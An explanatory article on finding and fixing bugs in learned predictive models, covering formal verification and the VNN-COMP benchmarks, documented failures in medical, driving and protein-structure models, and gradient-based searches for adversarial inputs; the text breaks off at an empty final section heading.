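# Finding and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models with automated verification

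## What counts as a bug in a learned model

A learned predictive model is a computer program that turns an input into a prediction, and its exact behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. It may label a photograph from its pixels, estimate the remaining life of an aircraft bearing from a window of sensor readings, or predict a set of generator outputs from the electricity demand across a power grid. Engineers choose the program's general form but leave many of its numbers, called weights, open. During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a collection of examples with known answers. The engineers then run the finished model on the test set, a second collection that played no part in training, and report the share of correct answers or the average error.

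Most learned predictive models are now neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, write this as x = W·y + B followed by σ(x), where y holds the previous layer's values, W the weights and B the constants, and σ is the non-linear function. σ is often the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

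A test score is an average over a collected set of inputs, so a model can score very well and still fail badly on some inputs. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, show a photograph of a three-toed sloth that an image classifier labels correctly with more than 99 percent confidence. When they change each pixel by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice, the classifier labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99 percent confidence. No ordinary test set would contain the altered picture.

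Collecting more test inputs helps less than one might hope. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, points out that a tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, while an engineer who relies on the system needs to know that at most n exist. The paper quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

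The gap between a model's average and worst-case performance can be measured. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an image classifier trained specifically to withstand small changes to pixel values. It labels 83.54 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.04 percent of the images, a program also proved that the label stays correct under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The program ran out of time on another 6.58 percent. The remaining correctly labeled images, about 11 percent of the test set, each have a nearly identical copy that the classifier gets wrong.

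### Bugs as broken specifications

In a March 2019 essay, Kohli and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, applied the ordinary programming definition of a bug, "any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification", to learned models. But a learned model has no written specification. Its training examples show what it should do on finitely many inputs and leave the rest open, so somebody has to state the requirement separately.

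A specification usually says that for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y. Here f is the model, X is a set of inputs (normally infinite), and Y is the set of outputs that whoever writes the specification will accept. A *counterexample* is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. One counterexample proves that the model breaks the specification, but when X is infinite, testing inputs one at a time can't prove that the model meets it. A labelled test image fits the same form, with X containing only that image and Y only the correct label, so test accuracy is the share of these single-input specifications that the model meets.

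Kohli and colleagues set out three tasks, and much of the later research falls under one or another of them:

1. Test a model against its specification efficiently, by searching for the worst case instead of sampling at random.
2. Train models so that they meet a list of specifications as well as fitting the data.
3. Prove that a model meets a specification for all possible inputs in the region.

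The group was working on all three and acknowledged that the last was difficult. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, had developed algorithms over decades, but these did not scale easily to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters and no structure a person could follow.

### An example network

A network with two inputs is enough to show most of the ideas, and its answers can be worked out by hand. Let x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1], and let

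h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so y = 2. At (0, 1), the first unit equals 1 and the second equals 0, so y = 1. At (−1, 0), both sums are negative, so y = 0.

The maximum of y follows from three cases. If both sums are positive, x2 cancels and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y = x1 + |x2|, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y = 0. The maximum is therefore 2, and the network reaches it at every point on the edge x1 = 1. So the specification "for every input in the square, y ≤ 2.5" holds, and "y ≤ 1.5" fails, with (1, 0) as a counterexample.

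Even here, an average is a poor guide to the worst case. The mean of y over the square is 2/3, a third of the maximum. The specification "y ≤ 1.99" is false, but the inputs that violate it fill only about 0.25 percent of the square, in a thin strip along one edge. A tester who draws 100 points at random will miss the strip, and so find no violation, about 78 percent of the time. Drawing more points solves this problem with two inputs, but not with the 150,528 input values of VGGNet-16, an image classifier in the VNN-COMP 2026 set.

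### Kinds of specification

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which research groups submit programs that try to prove or refute specifications. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems over 553 networks, and the problems are a good sample of the requirements people currently set for models.

Researchers have studied *local robustness* more than any other property. It requires the prediction to stay the same for every input within a set distance ε of a given input. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so the region X is a small box around the given point. Suppose the example network gives the label "high" when y is above 1. The label is "high" at (1, 0) and throughout any box around it of radius ε less than 0.5, because y is at least 2·(1 − ε) in that box. A box of radius 0.5 includes (0.5, 0), where y is exactly 1, so the label is no longer "high" and robustness fails.

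The box can also contain vectors that represent sentences. One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, uses two small sentence classifiers. One should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. The proposers took each sentence of the class to be recognised, generated misspellings and paraphrases of it, and turned them all into vectors of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the same label to every point in the smallest box around those vectors. It failed in 662 of 1,080 cases. This is less serious than it sounds, because a counterexample here is a vector somewhere in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

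Models that predict a number can have other kinds of requirements. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time, which maintenance crews could use to schedule its replacement. Besides robustness, the company asked for *monotonicity* (when an input shifts steadily one way, by 5 to 20 percent in these problems, the estimate must not move the wrong way) and *output ranges* (if the readings lie in given intervals, the estimate must lie in a given interval too). The interest in these properties is partly regulatory. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study by Collins and the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), applied formal methods to an estimator for aircraft bearings and matched them to objectives in the agency's guidance on certifying machine learning. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network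 Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) turned the written requirements for such an estimator, including stability and monotonicity, into mathematical properties that existing tools could check.

*Physical limits* come up in power grids. Operators must repeatedly solve an optimisation problem, AC optimal power flow, to decide how much each generator should produce. A network can predict the solution, but its predictions may violate physical constraints. The specifications in this set therefore cover four constraints: power entering and leaving each node must balance, and line flows, generator outputs and voltages must stay within their limits. Because the networks only approximate the solution, the specifications require the worst violation to stay below a tolerance.

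These constraints involve sines and cosines of the network's outputs, which the specification language of the time could not express. The proposers therefore attached extra layers that compute the violation, so that the property to check is again an upper limit on an output. The same method handles cases where the allowed outputs depend on the input. In a set of problems about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the proposers copied the inputs through to the output layer so that the specification could compare the two.

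Some requirements cannot be checked on one input at a time. *Global robustness*, in the definition Fukuda and colleagues use, requires that for any two inputs in the region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, the outputs differ by at most δ. Their example is an adaptive cruise control, which should brake similarly in any two nearly identical traffic situations within its operating range. In the example network, changing each input by 0.1 can change y by at most 0.2, so the property holds for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. For the same ε, it fails for δ = 0.1, as the pair of inputs (0.9, 0) and (1, 0) shows, with outputs 1.8 and 2. Monotonicity also compares the outputs for two inputs. The example network is monotone in x1, since neither hidden unit falls as x1 rises, but not in x2, since y = |x2| when x1 = 0.

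A specification can also compare two networks. Engineers often shrink a model before they deploy it, by deleting weights or storing them with fewer digits, and tests of the original may not hold for the smaller model. *Equivalence* requires the old and new outputs to stay within a tolerance of each other, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* treats the case of a network that engineers have validated and then pruned. If the example network is compressed into y′ = h1 + 0.9·h2, the two outputs differ by 0.1·h2. This difference is largest at (1, −1), where it equals 0.2, so the networks are equivalent with a tolerance of 0.25 but not with a tolerance of 0.1.

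Ladner and colleagues report the results below for α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 contest. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. NN4Sys is a collection of networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as estimating how many rows a database query will return.

| Problem set | What the specification requires | Holds | Fails | Undecided |
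|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Same label for all points in a box around a sentence's variants | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | Bounded error, monotonicity | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Power flow | Violation of physical limits below a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | Ten safety properties of the turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
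| Monotonic ACAS Xu | Monotonicity | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | A relation between two networks of the same structure | 46 | 4 | 0 |

The proposers picked the problems, often for their difficulty, so these counts don't measure how often models fail in use. In the power-flow set, they adjusted the tolerances until a simple gradient-guided search no longer found violations easily, but the contest programs still found six. The 50 failures for monotonic ACAS Xu probably reflect the requirement more than the networks, because there is no reason to expect a network to be monotone unless its data or training push it that way. Checking whether a model meets a specification doesn't establish whether the specification captures what people want.

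### ONNX and VNN-LIB

A program that checks specifications needs both the network and the requirement in a form it can read. ONNX is a file format that stores the network's weights and the graph of operations that turns inputs into outputs. VNN-LIB is a language for writing the requirement. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two are kept separate so that the checker can work on the same file that engineers deploy, not a translation of it.

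A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample and not the property. To ask whether the example network satisfies y ≤ 2.5, one writes down what a violation would look like:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1. (A complete file also begins with a line giving the language version.) If some input satisfies all the lines at once, the answer is "sat", for satisfiable, and the property is false, though newcomers often take "sat" to mean that it holds. If no input does, the answer is "unsat" and the property is proved.

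Version 1.0 of the language had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted incompatible dialects. It had no way to state whether numbers were exact or rounded. It also assumed one network with one input and one output, so anyone who wanted to check global robustness had to combine two copies of the network into a single ONNX file and verify that instead of the file they would deploy. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. The keyword "equal-to" marks a second copy of the same network, which is needed to check monotonicity and global robustness, and "isomorphic-to" marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. Roy and colleagues note that a checker can then reuse what it has deduced about one network when checking the other, which saves a lot of time. ONNX itself still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A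 working group took up the problem in 2024 and has announced no release date.

### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove that the network satisfies the specification or to find a counterexample. Often it returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone with a useless program that always returns "unknown" (sound) or always returns "proved" (complete).

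A guarantee depends on soundness, which plausible methods can lack. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples many inputs, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and returns "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound.

Sound methods instead use a range at least as wide as the true one. In the example network, h1 and h2 can each reach 2, so a verifier that bounds them separately and adds the results can prove only that y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 2.5, which is also true. The bound is loose because adding the separate maximums doesn't account for the fact that h1 and h2 are never both 2 at the same input. Kohli and colleagues described a much more precise verification method in 2019, though they still classed it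 as sound but incomplete. Such a method may also produce a false alarm, a supposed counterexample that exists only in the widened range. Fukuda and colleagues' remedy is to run the network on the suspect input and check the output.

Anybody can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but a "proved" result covers infinitely many inputs, and a user normally has to trust the program that produced it. The VNN-COMP rules reflect this difference. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation and settle the matter by evaluating the input it submits.

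A complete verifier can settle every question if given enough time, but that can be a long time. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now settles all 186 problems in that set with a limit of 116 seconds for each. On six larger image classifiers, it left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

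## Kinds of bugs found in deployed predictive systems

The altered sloth photograph fooled a classifier because someone had searched for a change that would fool it. But many failures of predictive systems happen on ordinary inputs, such as a patient in an emergency department or a school bus at a stop. Sorting these failures by cause is useful because the remedies differ. More training data may fix a model trained on few examples of closed freeway lanes, but it won't fix a model whose designers chose the wrong quantity to predict.

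### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives correct answers on a model's training and test data but wrong answers under other conditions. The best-known examples come from research models that classify chest X-rays, so the evidence comes from experiments, not from harm to patients.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested networks on 158,323 radiographs from three US institutions. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.931 on new images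 from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from the third.

Part of the explanation is that 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH images. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUC of 0.861. Networks could easily learn something close to this rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital system, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. One of the clues it used was a metal marker that staff place on the patient.

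The problem came back in 2020, when many groups built classifiers for COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from new hospitals. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a data set from a single region, but models trained on one showed a similar gap. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. They pointed to differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning.

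Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not have exposed any of this, because a shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) make this point in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, a study of flaws planted in small radiotherapy networks.

The example network shows this exactly. Suppose we want to learn its output y, but training produces a simpler model, g = max(0, 2·x1), which ignores x2. The two agree wherever |x1| ≥ |x2|, which is half the square. If all the training and test inputs come from that half, g gets a perfect score, even though y is 1 and g is 0 at (0, 1).

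### The wrong training target

A model can predict its target accurately and still do harm if the target is a poor stand-in for what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this fault in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The product predicted each patient's future medical costs, and the health systems treated the result as a measure of medical need.

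The United States health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score from a model that predicted spending. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically referred from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

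The model was designed to predict cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the usual check of predictions against outcomes would have missed the bias. It appeared only when the researchers compared scores with the number of chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. The paper describes this as an experiment, not a change to the product in use. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

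### Failure at new sites

Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Across external validations, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

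The move to new hospitals may have been only part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version took antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could score well through the shortcut of repeating the doctor's judgement, which is of little use as a warning. They also mention that Epic had compared the model against nonclinical labels for sepsis, so the target may have been wrong too. A deployed system can have several of these faults at once, and a low AUC does not show which ones are present.

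Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees trained locally to predict sepsis under a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. The first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the new version on its own past patients. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Performance still varied by site, and the two health systems whose data came only from large specialist hospitals had the lowest AUCs. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan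 had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught a smaller share of its cases than Emory did.

False alarms remain common. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. With the threshold at 14, the model flags about 25 of them and about 163 patients who don't develop it, so only 13 percent of flagged patients are true cases. The burden looks heavier when counted by score instead of by patient, because staff across the four sites would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

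These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30.1 percent of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition in that gap. The new target is also imperfect because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they received antibiotics and had body fluids tested, so someone with untreated sepsis would count as not having it.

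The replacement has therefore fixed part of the problem, but only for the hospitals that use it. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still running the first.

### Underspecification

Two models from the same training process with the same test score are not always interchangeable, though engineers often treat them as if they were. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes experiments that show this. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

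The 50 models had nearly the same accuracy on the usual test images. When the researchers damaged the images in common ways, such as with motion blur or pixelation, accuracy varied between models by orders of magnitude more on some of the tests. D'Amour and Heller call the cause *underspecification*, a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those the training process enforces.

The random seed also affected research models for medical use. It changed how well models for eye disease worked with a camera type absent from their training data, and how well models for skin conditions worked on different skin types. In models that predict acute kidney injury, it changed how much they relied on the patient's physiology versus signals from the hospital's operations. These were all laboratory results, and the blog post does not trace any failure in a deployed product to a seed.

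In the example, y and g both fit every training point in the region where they agree, so the data don't favor either one and the choice may depend on the starting weights. Underspecification differs from a shortcut in that it is a fault in the process that makes the models, rather than in one finished model. A team may test one model thoroughly, retrain it with the same code and data, and get a model that behaves differently in use. D’Amour and Heller recommend writing a set of stress tests for each application. These tests have to be rerun after every retraining, because a pass applies only to the weights that were tested.

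### Perception and prediction in driving software

Waymo operates driverless taxis. When it recalls their software, it files a report with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports are unusually informative about a predictive system in daily use, though most give the cause in only a sentence or two.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions and Waymo reported nine more, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to how the software detected or responded to the object. It finished updating the fleet in December 2024 and said that the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of further collisions, not that it would prevent them all.

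Bugs in handling construction zones have been harder to fix. In April and May 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into closed or active work areas on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the Bay Area, the cars passed between the cones marking the closure. In June, Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles, changing how the software recognises zones, sets priorities and controls speed, and began returning them to freeways.

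By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight cases between October 1 and November 6. Waymo issued another update on November 6, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California then barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the resulting recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Waymo told Reuters that nobody was hurt and that it was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

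A system can detect a hazard and still respond to it wrongly. A May 2026 recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, followed a case in which an empty car encountered a flooded road that it could not cross. The software could detect the water but only slow down instead of stopping, so better recognition alone would not fix the bug.

In the school-bus recall, a change to one component exposed a fault in another. US law generally requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing. Waymo's software had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and this had caused no known problems around stopped school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall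 Report 25E084* (2025) describes this sequence but doesn't specify whether the changed predictor was a learned model.

Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on September 22, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company knows of 12 police citations between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. Its fleet drove about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Road tests before release can easily miss a fault this rare, especially if few of the test miles include a stopped school bus.

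Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles by November 17, 2025, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, along with Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The cause of the later incidents is still unknown, and may be the original fault or a different one with the same result.

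### Predictions that break known physics

Drug researchers use neural networks to predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together. The networks learn from structures that scientists have measured, but they can still produce arrangements that no real molecule could have.

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is the best-known model of this type. Its 2024 paper, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues), reports that 4.4 percent of its predictions on a standard test set had a handedness error, in which part of the molecule came out as its mirror image. The model also sometimes placed atoms on top of one another. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model with an optional step that uses physical rules to steer each prediction away from both kinds of error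 as the model generates it.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models would still place a ligand in a pocket where it should no longer bind. The protein tested normally binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. One test replaced the amino acids lining the binding pocket with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of what holds ATP in place. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. The models still often kept ATP in or near its original position.

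This suggests that the models had partly memorised where ATP sits in proteins of this family. The experiment was done on a computer, and the researchers inferred from physical principles that ATP would no longer bind, without measuring the altered proteins. Proteins with such changes are also rare in nature. The result still matters to anyone who uses these models to predict how a mutation affects a drug, because the prediction depends on the model responding to the mutation.

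### Which of these bugs can become specifications

Physical geometry is easy to put into a specification. The rule that no two atoms may be closer than a set distance is a formula over the model's output, like the power-grid limits in the VNN-COMP problems. Proving that the model obeys this rule for every protein would be far beyond current verifiers, but a short program can check each prediction before anyone uses it. Whether the ligand binds is harder to specify, because no simple formula gives the right answer.

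Engineers can also turn a known shortcut into a specification if they can isolate the misleading feature. For example, they could require that the diagnosis stay the same when only the pixels of the metal marker change. This would not cover the many other differences between hospitals, which affect the whole image and nobody has listed.

Engineers can look for underspecification by checking whether two equally accurate models are equivalent. In the example, y and g fail this check at (0, 1) with a tolerance of 0.5. Engineers can use this counterexample to see where the training data did not determine the answer, but a person still has to decide which model is right.

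In driving software, it is easier to specify how the car should respond to a scene than how it should perceive one. The rule "stay stopped while the bus's red lights are flashing" is easy to write if we take the software's internal record of the scene as given, and it would have ruled out the behaviour Waymo found in 2025. But nobody has a formula for which camera images show a closed lane.

Correct behavior is hardest to specify for the health-risk score. The score would have met a requirement that predictions match costs, and no one can compute medical need from the model's inputs. The sepsis model poses a different problem because its users want few missed cases among next year's patients at their own hospital. That is a claim about an average over a population, not about every input in a region, so it can be tested on local data but not settled by a proof about the weights.

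| Cause | Main case | Where the fault appeared | Can it be written as a formal specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Chest X-ray classifiers | Experiments | Only for a known feature that engineers can isolate |
| Wrong training target | Health-risk score | In use | No |
| Move to new sites | Epic sepsis model | In use | No, because the requirement concerns a population |
| Underspecification | 50 image classifiers | Experiments | Partly, by adding requirements or comparing models |
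| Perception failure | Closed freeway lanes | In use | Only around chosen example images |
| Wrong prediction or response | Stopped school buses | In use | Yes for the response, once the software has recognised the bus |
| Broken physics | Protein-ligand models | Experiments | Yes for geometry, no for whether the ligand binds |

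## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

To make the search for counterexamples more effective, researchers define a score for how close an input comes to breaking the specification, because a pass or fail result alone doesn't show where to try next. For "y ≤ 1.5" in the example network, the score can be s = y − 1.5, which is positive at counterexamples and zero or negative everywhere else. The search is then an optimisation problem of finding the input in the square with the largest s.

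An image classifier computes one number per label, called a logit, and predicts the label with the highest logit. A natural score is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the right one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses this margin instead of the probabilities that classifiers usually report, because logits change more linearly with the input and are easier to optimise.

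### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to climb the score is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which keeps its name even when the score goes up. The gradient ∇s(x) lists how fast the score rises as each input rises. Each step of the search is

x ← Π(x + α·∇s(x))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means setting any coordinate that has passed its limit equal to the limit.

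Suppose a search on the example network starts at (0.5, 0) with α = 0.1. Both hidden units are on, so y = 2·x1 and the gradient is (2, 0). The first step goes to (0.7, 0) and the second to (0.9, 0), where y = 1.8 already breaks the specification. The third step overshoots to (1.1, 0), and the projection moves the point back to (1, 0), where y = 2.

A search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves. Both sums are negative there, so both units are off, small changes to the input don't affect y, and the gradient is zero.

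Restarting from other random points solves this problem. Both units are off in a quarter of the square, and PGD climbs to the edge x1 = 1 from almost everywhere else. One random start therefore fails one time in four, but five starts all fail only about one time in 1,000. Twenty steps per start are enough, so five starts take 100 steps in total. The same search finds a violation of "y ≤ 1.99" just as easily, whereas 100 random points usually include no violation.

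In larger networks, the search can also get stuck at a local maximum, a point that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined this problem on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Across as many as 100,000 restarts, PGD reached similar values, with no extreme outliers. The paper presents this as evidence that PGD is close to the best any gradient-based search can do. That is plausible for the models it examined, but there could still be a much worse input that none of the restarts reached.

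Results from VNN-COMP 2026 suggest how many violations a simple search can find. One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately minimal. It runs PGD and, if that finds nothing, tries a quick method of proof. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 violations in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. Some of the gap may be because SuperSimple took part in 17 problem sets and the winner in 24. The organisers also marked 14 of SuperSimple's answers as incorrect or missing a counterexample.

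More than half of the winner's violations came from the small safeNLP sentence classifiers, so the totals are weak evidence about large models. Still, the two programs differed much more in the number of proofs, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for the winner.

### Defences that only defeated the search

In 2017 and 2018, many researchers proposed image classifiers that were supposed to withstand small changes to pixels. A search for counterexamples is called an *attack*, a method of preventing them is a *defence*, and *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. Uesato and colleagues define a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case risk and the risk measured with that attack.

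They showed how large the gap could be by retesting five published defences with stronger attacks. On a scale of 0 to 255, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 in the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and by up to 2 in the larger ones of ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
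| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% at most |
| Non-differentiable image transformations | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random image transformations | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level Guided Denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

A common mistake was to attack an undefended classifier and then test the defended one on the resulting images. If the defended classifier labels those images correctly, it may still fail on many others.

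Uesato and colleagues mainly used SPSA, a search method that needs no gradient. It picks a random sign for each coordinate, moves the input a distance δ in that direction, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two scores. Averaging these comparisons over many random directions estimates the slope across a finite distance. In the example network, this works even at (−0.5, 0), where PGD stalls. With δ = 0.5, the average over the four possible sign patterns is (0.5, 0), which points towards the edge x1 = 1.

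Athalye, Carlini and Wagner independently reached the same conclusion in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the defence's design left gradient search without a useful direction. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

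The example network shows the same effect if engineers add a step that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the input then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD stalls, even though (1, 0) is still a counterexample. Athalye and colleagues get around defences of this type by running the network with the rounding step in place but computing the gradient as if it weren't there. With that gradient, the search climbs from (0.5, 0) as before.

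Attackers can get around defences that transform the image at random by averaging the gradient over many transformations. A third group of defences put the image through a long chain of computations that made the gradient vanish or explode, and Athalye and colleagues got around this by rewriting the problem in other variables.

In both studies, adversarial training, which trains a model on the counterexamples that PGD finds, withstood attacks better than most other defences tested, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was still only about 47 percent.

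Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search is too weak. One is that a single large step beats many small ones. Others are that an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or that random sampling finds counterexamples that PGD misses. The search is also at fault if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit, since any image can then become any other.

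### Current practice

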